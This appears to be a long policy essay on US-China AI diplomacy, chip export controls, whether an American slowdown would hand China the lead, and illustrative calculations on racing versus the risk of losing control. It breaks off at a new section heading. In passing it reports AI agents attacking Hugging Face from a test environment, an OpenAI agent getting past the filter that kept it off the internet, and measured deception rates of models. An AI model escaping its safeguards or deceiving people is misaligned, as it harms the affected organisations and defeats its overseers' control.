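The two governments had announced the talks in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, but their published texts differ slightly, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange by November, and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders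 had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two countries have begun negotiating about superintelligence in the sense that worries safety advocates.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the aims were to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. He also said that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

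Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi went ahead with the meeting. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and had reason to make Xi sound responsible. Even so, Beijing did not require the United States to withdraw the chip rules before it would discuss safety, which weakens the claim that the United States can't have both chip controls and safety talks with China.

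Trump was less interested in rules. On the same day he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation to stifle it, according to Veja. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. BigGo is a news aggregator, so the phrase needs better confirmation. Bessent was more specific on 20 November, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That seems to extend a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that people should control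 any decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI either country may build, but the incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an American operation, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, weeks before they signed the partial ban on nuclear tests. They were able to talk about accidents while they were still rivals, though this did not stop their arms race. The details of the US-China channel were still unsettled when the presidents met in Shenzhen.

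Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and Congress may have passed the chip measures in the defence bill by then. Washington could in principle offer to relax its controls in return for limits on AI that both countries could check. If Congress bans sales of the best chips for at least 18 months, Trump will have much less to offer during that time, which is partly why hawks want the ban. Safety advocates who hope for a treaty may then have helped to take away one of the few things Beijing wants enough to bargain for.

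## Whether a US slowdown would hand the lead to China

Beijing may take years to agree to limit AI, or may never agree, and until it does the United States could slow down only on its own. Many opponents of AI safety rules think this would give China the lead. David Sacks argued that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, disagrees with him. He may be right about some kinds of slowdown and wrong about others. That depends largely on how much of China's progress comes from following America's.

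### Rules, unilateral pauses and matched pauses

People use "slowdown" to mean at least three things. One is safety rules that add to developers' costs but let them keep working. Another is a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops or slows down while its rivals carry on. A third is a matched pause, in which the rivals also stop or slow down.

A company that pauses alone will mostly lose ground to its American competitors, so China gains only if all the leading American companies hold back. America would lose little of its lead in a matched pause with China if both countries complied, and most campaigners want this kind of pause. Even Pause AI, the most radical group in Scott Alexander's November 2025 discussion of the subject, asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty. The warning that a slowdown would hand China the lead therefore applies mainly to safety rules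 and unilateral pauses.

### What safety rules cost

Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten was mostly about safety rules. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. These require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government if so.

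To estimate the cost, Alexander started with the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. A big company would pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent of training costs instead. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

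Alexander assumed that the US had a tenfold compute advantage over China. On that assumption, if safety rules made training 2 per cent more expensive, an American company could still train a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best, instead of ten times.

Alexander also thought China was hardly competing to have the best model. In his account, Chinese planners expect to need ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, they will accept models a year or two behind America's and try to win by deploying AI faster in factories, robots and drones. He called this strategy "fast follow", and it would make little sense if Beijing expected superintelligence soon. If he is right, the rules most likely to help China would be those on AI users, of whom safety advocates ask almost nothing. One such rule is Colorado's 2024 law requiring schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether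 their AI discriminates.

Alexander thought chip exports mattered far more than safety rules. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. It would add 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell China its better chips. Alexander thought Sacks was inconsistent in opposing safety rules for fear of China while supporting those sales.

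He doubted that safety rules would, on balance, slow America down. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A small rule now might also prevent a much heavier one after a disaster.

Alexander's estimate of 1 per cent of a company's budget fits the laws that legislators were considering in 2025, but some safety advocates have since asked for stricter rules. Under the system that Amodei proposed in June 2026, the government could block a model that failed its tests, which would delay the company by months.

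### Krishnan's reply

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, the writer Rohit Krishnan (not Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser) agreed with most of Alexander's points but rejected his conclusion. He objected mainly to Alexander's figure of 1 or 2 per cent, arguing that rules slow down a whole company as well as costing it the salaries of the people who deal with them. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thought they held the business back by far more than that. He also doubted that the young researchers whom AI companies compete to hire would want more compliance work. One reader who knows many such researchers replied that most of them want companies to build AGI with some care, and that many have moved to Anthropic.

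Krishnan did not measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he conceded that the company presumably thinks they are worth it. Alexander had already raised his first estimate tenfold to allow for delay and complexity. But Krishnan was right that a percentage of the training budget is a poor measure of lost time.

Krishnan also objected that China might not remain a follower, because the Communist Party can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity, and DeepSeek's founder has said he believes in superintelligence. He also argued that rules tend to accumulate, and pointed to financial regulation after the 2008 crisis and aviation security after the attacks of September 2001.

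He then listed five things that nobody knows: how suddenly AI will improve, how hard alignment is, how many companies will have the best AI, how much rules slow them down, and how long China needs to catch up. Four possible settings for each give 1,024 futures. Krishnan asked Claude to assign probabilities to them and did not claim that the results were accurate. His decision tree is more useful:

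- Safety rules are a disaster if AI can rapidly improve itself, the race is close and the rules really do slow America down.
- If AI can improve itself but America has a lasting compute advantage, a delay of six months might be fine.
- If AI improves gradually, safety rules do the most harm when they make ordinary businesses slower to adopt it.

Krishnan also wrote that losing to China would make America something like Europe, which is "not that bad", if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but that "losing is forever" if AI becomes godlike.

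Krishnan supported whistleblower protections, testing before release and, probably, chip embargoes. He and Alexander disagreed more about what would come after the laws of 2025 than about the laws themselves.

### The lead in months

A simple, purely illustrative calculation converts these figures into time. It assumes that the compute used to train the best models grows fivefold each year, and that a model's ability depends only on compute. The lead of a country with *R* times its rival's compute is then the time the rival needs to increase its compute *R*-fold, which is log *R* ÷ log 5 years. A tenfold advantage gives a lead of 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

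Making training 2 per cent more expensive uses up log 1.02 ÷ log 5 years of that lead, or about four and a half days. A 10 per cent increase uses up about three weeks. Alexander considered a much worse case, in which ten rules each raised the cost of training by 10 per cent. Together they would multiply the cost by 2.6 and use up seven months.

The same formula applied to the Institute for Progress's three projections gives these leads:

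| Compute America adds, compared with China | Lead |
|---|---|
| 31 times as much (no smuggling) | 26 months |
| 10 times as much (smuggling continues) | 17 months |
| Twice as much (Nvidia sells China better chips) | 5 months |

If America's compute fell from ten times China's to twice China's, its lead would shrink by a year, about 80 times as much as if it used 2 per cent of its compute for safety. But the projections cover only the chips that each country adds in one year, so the loss would approach a year only if the lower ratio lasted for several years.

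By the same calculation, a month's delay uses up as much of the lead as a 14 per cent increase in the cost of training, so whether Krishnan is right depends on how long tests and paperwork delay developers. Alexander's estimate of a few days is about right if staff can do this work while the next model is already in training. But if a developer has to wait for approval before starting the next model, a month's wait for each of three models would delay it by three months.

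### Measured gaps

Measured gaps between American and Chinese models are smaller than 17 months. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, and the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch's list covered models up to December 2025.

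Many of the newer figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best of these had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch's previous estimate was three months. Neither figure measures the gap between America and China, because some open-weight models come from American companies, including OpenAI and Google, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

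The gap also depends on the skill tested. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were six to seven months behind on hacking and other cyber tasks in October 2026, and the best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). The British government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. It had estimated the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports.

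All of these are what *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) calls backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. Anyone deciding whether to slow down would rather know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which is a forecast. The two can be quite different. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, by yaroslavvb's calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). But the best American model already scored 60, and the 3.4 months do not show how soon a Chinese model would reach that.

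Release dates may also understate America's lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### Why compute predicts a bigger lead

Estimates of America's compute advantage vary, but they all predict a longer lead than anyone has measured. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put America's share of total computing capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, a ratio of about six. The Institute for Progress estimated that the top American laboratories had about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The formula above gives 21 months for the same ratio. The institute's shorter figure implies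 models improve as if compute grew about 13-fold a year, presumably because algorithms get better too. On that assumption, using 2 per cent of compute for safety would shorten the lead by less than three days.

One explanation for the mismatch is that Chinese companies copy American ones. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation recovers about six and a half of the 13 months, as much as Chinese companies would gain from having four times as many chips. However, it had little evidence on how much distilled data improves a model, and it relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Besides distilling American models, they can buy the same training data a few months later for much less, use methods that American companies have already proved, and read published research. According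 to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic accused Alibaba of exchanging 151 million messages with Claude in a three-month campaign.

The other explanation is that total compute is the wrong measure. American companies use only part of theirs to train frontier models, and much of the rest to serve customers and run experiments. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. It judged that China already had enough to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American compute at nine times China's, but one leading American laboratory's compute at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. In the illustration, a ratio of 3.5 gives a lead of nine months, which is close to the measured gap even without any copying.

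If Chinese companies stay close by copying American ones, an American slowdown will leave them less to copy, and they will slow down too. But if they stay close because each has nearly enough chips of its own, they will keep going.

Suppose America is seven months ahead and stops completely. If none of China's speed depends on American progress, China catches up in seven months. If half of it does, China slows to half speed and takes 14 months. In general, the lead lasts seven months divided by the fraction of its speed that China keeps. If America slowed down instead of stopping, the same formula would give the extra time it could gain.

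| Share of China's speed that depends on America | Time America can take before China draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| A quarter | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months |

Nobody has measured this share. The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes half the gap is a different quantity. The share would probably shrink as China caught up, because there would be less left to copy, which makes it easier for China to close the gap than to take the lead.

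American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers recovered hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts before it added similar protections, and in fewer than 1 per cent afterwards. ChinaTalk doubts the protections will hold. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and a model's code and actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If the protections do hold, the gap should widen towards the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk expects without copying. China's progress would then depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would shrink the larger lead faster.

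One proposal is for American companies to hold each new model for an extra six months of testing, which would slow the copying without slowing development. Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. The drawback for safety advocates is that a model can escape before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were in a test environment.

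### Amodei's call for pacing

In January 2026 Amodei thought that even substantially slowing AI development was untenable, but on 12 September he asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for the change. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

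Amodei had thought that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the models of the time. Now he called the current models an "almost endless gold mine" for such research. He believed that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels, used for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want companies to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

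1. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

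The essay also links to an open letter from AI company employees on pacing. Alberto (2026), a blogger who covers the industry, reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too.

Epoch measured America's lead at seven months, so if America took an extra year and China's speed did not depend on America's at all, China would reach the critical level first. In the illustration, America could take the year and stay ahead only if about 40 per cent of China's speed depended on America's, and two years only if about 70 per cent did. If copying stopped and the lead grew to 13 or 14 months, America could take one year without relying on China to slow down. Taking two years would probably require China's agreement.

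Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei knew democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore combined the slowdown with chip controls and the other measures against China that Anthropic already favoured, such as action against distillation.

Beijing dismissed Amodei's slowdown plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Its reaction shows how hard the plan's third step would be while the plan also cuts off China's chips. In Washington, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The writer Elliot Leavy agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

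Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that America could not simply stop while China continued, but asked what a lead meant: in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He thought Amodei had mostly asserted, rather than shown, that a small advantage in models would become military dominance. If it would not, losing a few months of lead would matter less, and America could accept a longer slowdown.

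### Whether America can afford it

Parrack, writing in October for the research group Forethought, thought America had a large enough lead to pace its AI development. By this he meant running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute companies use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. He argued that America's real advantage was its lead of several years in compute rather than its lead of a few months in research.

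More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but extra researchers get in one another's way. Parrack therefore estimated that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. With that advantage, an American laboratory that had used up its lead could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much compute as its counterpart, it would move about 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule and still have more than 40 per cent of its compute to spare.

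America would also have far more AI workers. Suppose America has nine units of compute and China has one, and each country uses half a unit for research. America then has 8.5 units left to run AI and China has 0.5, which is Parrack's ratio of 17 to one. Parrack thought that if the two countries' models were about equally good, America could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

This is a good answer to people who think the lead is a few months of progress. But it assumes that American companies would keep most of their chips out of the race while they are level with China, though each would be tempted to use more compute than the others. It also assumes that having more AI workers makes up for any difference in their ability. If AI can improve itself quickly, a rival with one better model might not need as many copies.

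Parrack also suggested that a steadier pace might not slow America down. OpenAI had lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. A company that avoided such failures might progress as fast as one that rushed. This seems plausible for OpenAI in 2026, but American companies as a whole moved fast that year despite the failures.

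### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came close to testing the argument. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets a score) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

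On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past the filter that kept it off the internet. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported, and promised to resume training only when it had better safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

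Chinese models did well that summer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published on 21 August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the previous two months a breakout for open models. They thought Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

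But the pauses did not cause that success. Kimi K3 came out a month before OpenAI announced its first pause, and Moonshot must have trained it before that. The narrowing that Britain's AI Security Institute found also seems to have started before the pauses, because GLM-5.2, one of the two models it tested, was available by mid-June.

The published figures do not show whether Chinese companies gained anything from the pauses. A two-week pause is too short to detect in a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months and jumps with each model release. The pauses also covered only some kinds of work at two companies, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. In October, after the first pauses, Epoch put the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months, but without an earlier figure from the same test, this does not show a change. If Chinese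 companies depend on copying, the effect of having less to copy would appear only months later.

### When a slowdown would cede the lead

Ordinary safety rules would not by themselves give China the lead unless they cost far more than Alexander estimated. A unilateral US slowdown could, especially in certain circumstances.

A US slowdown would most obviously hand China the lead if it lasted longer than the lead itself while China continued at its own speed. Against a rival that copied nothing, a complete stop would use up a seven-month lead in seven months, and half speed would use it up in 14. A slowdown is also riskier if it comes late. Once AI does most of the research on its successors, a country that is a month behind may reach that stage while its rival waits, and then pull ahead. This is the scenario in which Krishnan feared disaster. One of his readers doubted that being first would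 be decisive even then, because a rival that started a few months later but improved faster could overtake the leader.

A failure of the chip controls during the slowdown would be at least as serious. Parrack's case depends on a ninefold advantage, and by Alexander's figures chip sales could quickly erode it. 80,000 Hours reports that about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, and that the biggest channel is renting chips abroad. America could therefore slow down for longer if the November 2026 rule on remote access works.

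Parrack also considers whether China might pool its compute while American companies could not. A single Chinese laboratory with most of the country's chips might then match any one American company, even with a ninth of the total. CSIS thought China could continue doing this as American companies moved to training runs of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, but expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. If so, pooling would help China most in the next few years, which is also when Amodei wants to slow down. There was no sign by late 2026 that Beijing was pooling compute, but an American slowdown might tempt it to.

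Finally, a slowdown is more dangerous if America can't end it. Krishnan worries that rules only accumulate, and Congress might take longer to repeal a cap on compute than China would take to catch up. A law could instead let the cap lapse when the US lead fell below, say, three months. But someone would have to measure the lead to within a few weeks, including for unreleased models, and current estimates differ by several months even for models that anyone can test.

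## Whether a Chinese lead is worse than uncontrolled AI

A slowdown that gave China the lead might still be worthwhile if a Chinese lead were much less bad than an AI nobody controls. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought Tegmark and Amodei disagreed mainly about this comparison. The commenter guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it, far above the 5 to 25 per cent he gave to an AI catastrophe. Someone who believed those numbers might accept a greater risk of losing control of AI to stay ahead of China.

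In *Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz found that supporters of an American lead usually assume the value judgement behind it and seldom defend it. The paper calls this judgement the "beneficial US hegemony thesis": other things equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

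A Chinese lead could raise the chance that somebody loses control of AI. It could also let the Communist Party keep its AI under control and use it to shape a worse future than Americans would. People often don't distinguish these two harms, and some cite whichever one suits their audience. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety advocates write, attributed about two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a greater risk of AI takeover and three-fifths to a worse future without a takeover.

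### Who would be more likely to lose control

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025), who is neither American nor Chinese, asked LessWrong readers to justify their preference for US government (USG) AGI. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2025 estimate of chip smuggling, replied that the Communist Party censors bad news, such as information about the origins of COVID-19, so the world would be less likely to hear about near-disasters or reckless decisions in a Chinese project. In America, voters, courts, nonprofits and a free press could all push a government project to be careful.

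Jackson Wagner added that China had far fewer people working on AI safety. He asked where its equivalents of METR and Britain's AI Security Institute were, whether any employee of a Chinese AI company had resigned in protest over safety, and which prominent Chinese scientists had warned of the danger. Another reader replied by citing a 2024 Concordia AI report that described Chinese experts discussing red lines and existential risk. Andrew Yao and HongJiang Zhang had warned of the danger through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Chinese discussion is still smaller than the American one.

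A sceptic replied to Grunewald that leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. But people know about the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's other escaped agents because American companies and outside investigators reported them. A similar accident in China would be much harder to discover.

The June 2026 LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* makes the opposite case. After hearing Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, on a podcast, its writer concluded that the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with keeping power might make it safer, because a party that tolerates no rivals would see an AI beyond its control as a threat to its rule. The writer thought the party was already willing to put other goals ahead of AI. It had turned down Nvidia's H200 chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, which gives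 companies less reason to buy the technology.

These decisions show that Beijing has other priorities, but stopping a dangerous AI system would be a harder decision. The party has a reason to want the system, since a powerful AI that obeyed it would secure its rule. Its officials would also have to recognise the danger and report it. The writer admitted that they might hide problems, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. The writer also admitted that a Chinese whistleblower would have to "speak 'up' not 'out'", which means that nobody else would hear a warning the party ignored.

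The post also found no evidence for the theory that training models to comply with censorship makes them better liars. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5 per cent, against about 47 and 59 per cent for two OpenAI models. Deception is a separate issue from how easily people can misuse a model, and DeepSeek did much worse than American models in a US government test of misuse.

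An EA Forum essay, *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, makes a better argument that a Chinese win would be dangerous. Because America is ahead, China would probably win only narrowly, after both countries had raced recklessly. But most of that danger would come from the closeness of the race, so a narrow American win would be dangerous too. According to the essay, Beijing might also merge its AI projects, which would end the race between Chinese companies but probably help only a little.

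### Whether a controlled Chinese future would be worse

The same writer judged the future mainly by people's welfare and expected life under a Chinese superintelligence to be fairly good for the average person. If nobody could overthrow the party, it might have less reason to police speech. A superintelligence might also plan the economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. The writer admitted that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, even when secure.

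The essay still favours an American lead, because its writer thinks the best futures will require moral progress. Societies have come to care more about women, minorities and animals, and the writer credits most of this to places where people can argue freely. A permanent dictatorship might keep its subjects comfortable and still miss most of what the future could offer. The writer objects to China's system of government rather than Chinese culture, and points to Taiwan's democracy.

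One reader slightly preferred a Chinese-led future, despite a family history with the Communist Party, and noted that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. Another had survey results that suggested otherwise, with about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsing extreme punishment that never ends, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. A third suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. The gap is small either way, and ordinary people's beliefs matter less if a few leaders control the AI.

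On LessWrong, a reader expected the Chinese Communist Party to share the wealth from AI more equally than American billionaires would. Wagner replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that China's repression in Xinjiang was worse than anything the United States had done to its own citizens. Wagner's main argument for America was that its voters can change the country's course every few years, including in response to AI.

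But elections help only if they still constrain whoever controls the AI, and Katzke and Futerman doubted that American democracy would survive winning the race. Like Aschenbrenner, the 2026 LessWrong writer expected Washington to take control of advanced AI from the companies. In that case, the good intentions of company founders would matter little. One reader said he would still rather trust the next administration, or the companies' chief executives, than the Chinese Communist Party.

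People outside both countries have less reason to prefer America. The 2026 writer, a citizen of a US ally, was probably happier for America to win but could see why much of the world would feel differently. In *About the US vs. China argument*, a forum discussion about whether anyone had made the case that Americans are "the good guys", one participant observed that China seems less inclined to go to war, then asked whether this was because it is more peaceful or because it is weaker. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer be weak, so its past restraint is a poor guide to what it would do.

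### An illustrative calculation

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these judgements combine. A future in which America leads and AI stays under control scores 1, loss of control scores 0, and a controlled future led by China scores *v*. If *v* is 0.9, the Chinese-led future is nearly as good as the American-led one, and if *v* is 0, it is as bad as losing control. Armstrong and colleagues used this scale, with *v* equal to 1 minus their measure of enmity.

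Suppose America has a 70 per cent chance of leading if it holds back and 90 per cent if it races, and that racing raises the risk of losing control from 20 to 25 per cent, whoever leads. The expected scores are:

- holding back: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.56 + 0.24*v*
- racing: 0.75 × (0.9 + 0.1*v*) = 0.675 + 0.075*v*

Racing scores higher only if 0.165*v* is less than 0.115, so *v* must be below about 0.70. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be at least 70 per cent as good as an American-led one should oppose racing, even though it makes an American lead much more likely.

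The answer depends heavily on how much danger racing adds:

| Risk of losing control if America races | Racing pays if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| 20% (no added risk) | 1.00 |
| 22% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.41 |
| 35% | 0.14 |
| 40% | −0.11 |

If the risk is above about 38 per cent, racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be worse than losing control of AI, for example because it would bring suffering on a vast scale. Some people fear that, and for them *v* is negative.

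The case for racing also depends on how much racing improves America's chances of leading. If it raised them only from 70 to 80 per cent, *v* would have to be below 0.44 for racing to be worthwhile. If it raised them from 90 to 95 per cent, *v* would have to be below about −0.18. So the more secure the American lead already is, the weaker the case for racing.

In the example so far, China and America are equally likely to lose control. If a Chinese-led project were instead 10 percentage points more likely to do so, whether or not America races, the threshold for *v* would rise from 0.70 to 0.79. If it were 10 points less likely, the threshold would fall to 0.62. If China's risk were 25 points higher than America's, racing would break even for someone who valued the two countries' futures equally. Grunewald's and Wagner's arguments about transparency and safety research could therefore justify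 racing by themselves, but only if those factors made a very large difference to the risk of losing control.

### The 5 per cent argument

In an EA Forum discussion, one commenter argued that pushing for an arms race was bad even if there was only a 5 per cent chance that alignment was hard. Someone replied that many supporters of racing think an AI aligned with China's values would be about as bad as a misaligned one. For them, a 5 per cent risk is worth taking if China is more than 5 per cent likely to end up with an aligned AI. The exchange ended with an objection that this view is unreasonable, because China's values presumably include people existing and having mostly good lives.

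The reply needs a small correction. America should compare the added risk with how much racing reduces China's chance of leading, which may be much less than the whole chance. Suppose racing raises the risk of losing control from zero to 5 per cent. If it also cuts China's chance of leading from 30 to 10 per cent, racing is worthwhile for anyone who puts *v* below about 0.76. But if it cuts China's chance only from 30 to 27 per cent, racing is not worthwhile even when *v* is 0, because 0.95 × 0.73 is slightly less than 0.70. The 5 per cent argument therefore works against someone who thinks racing would make little difference to who leads, or who does not much mind who leads.

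Another EA Forum writer built a simulation expecting it to favour holding back, but racing came out slightly ahead, by 0.75 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for AI built by a cautious international project. The simulation valued Chinese-led futures at 0.8 or more. Racing won partly because the simulation assumed that China would certainly build the technology first if America did not race, which a reader criticised. The writer had also chosen risk estimates that a typical reader might accept. The writer's own estimates put the risk at about 60 per cent, mostly from racing, and 45 per cent without it. On those estimates, racing was "pretty bad for safety".

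*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues more bluntly that if people who oppose slowing down accept that humanity can survive in some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, their plan for those scenarios is "to die". Someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be almost worthless can consistently accept that risk, but few supporters of racing describe their position this way.

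### What evidence can settle

Most of the inputs are empirical, including how much racing would improve America's chances, how much danger it would add and whether Chinese developers would be less careful. Evidence can narrow these disagreements, though for now most of the numbers are guesses. Whether a lead in AI would let a country shape the future at all is also empirical. Mateusz doubts it, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will. If a leading China could not rule the world, a Chinese lead would do less harm, and *v* would be closer to 1.

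*v* depends partly on a prediction about what the Communist Party would do and partly on a moral judgement about the result. Someone who values democracy for its own sake will choose a lower number than someone who cares only about welfare. It also depends on whose lives count. The EA Forum writer who built the simulation would not give up a tenth of his life to avoid living as people do in China, which suggests a *v* above 0.9 for a person alive today. The essay on a Chinese-led future included trillions of future beings and suggested that the gap between a pretty good civilisation and an excellent one could be astronomical, which could make *v* very low. But *v* is relative to an American-led future, so it should be higher if America would also fall far short of the best possible future.

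Two careful people can therefore accept the same facts and disagree about racing. With the first set of illustrative numbers, someone who puts *v* at 0.9 should oppose racing, and someone who puts it at 0.3 should favour it. Two people who agree that *v* is 0.5 will also disagree if one thinks racing adds 5 points of risk and the other thinks it adds 10.

They might still agree on a third option. Writers in Lawfare compare the United States and China to two runners who can agree to cancel a race, so that neither wins the prize or suffers the punishment for losing. For the person who puts *v* at 0.3, racing scores about 0.70. If that person valued a future the two countries shaped together as highly as an American-led one, an agreement would be better than racing if it kept the risk of losing control below about 30 per cent.

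## Speaking the language of national security

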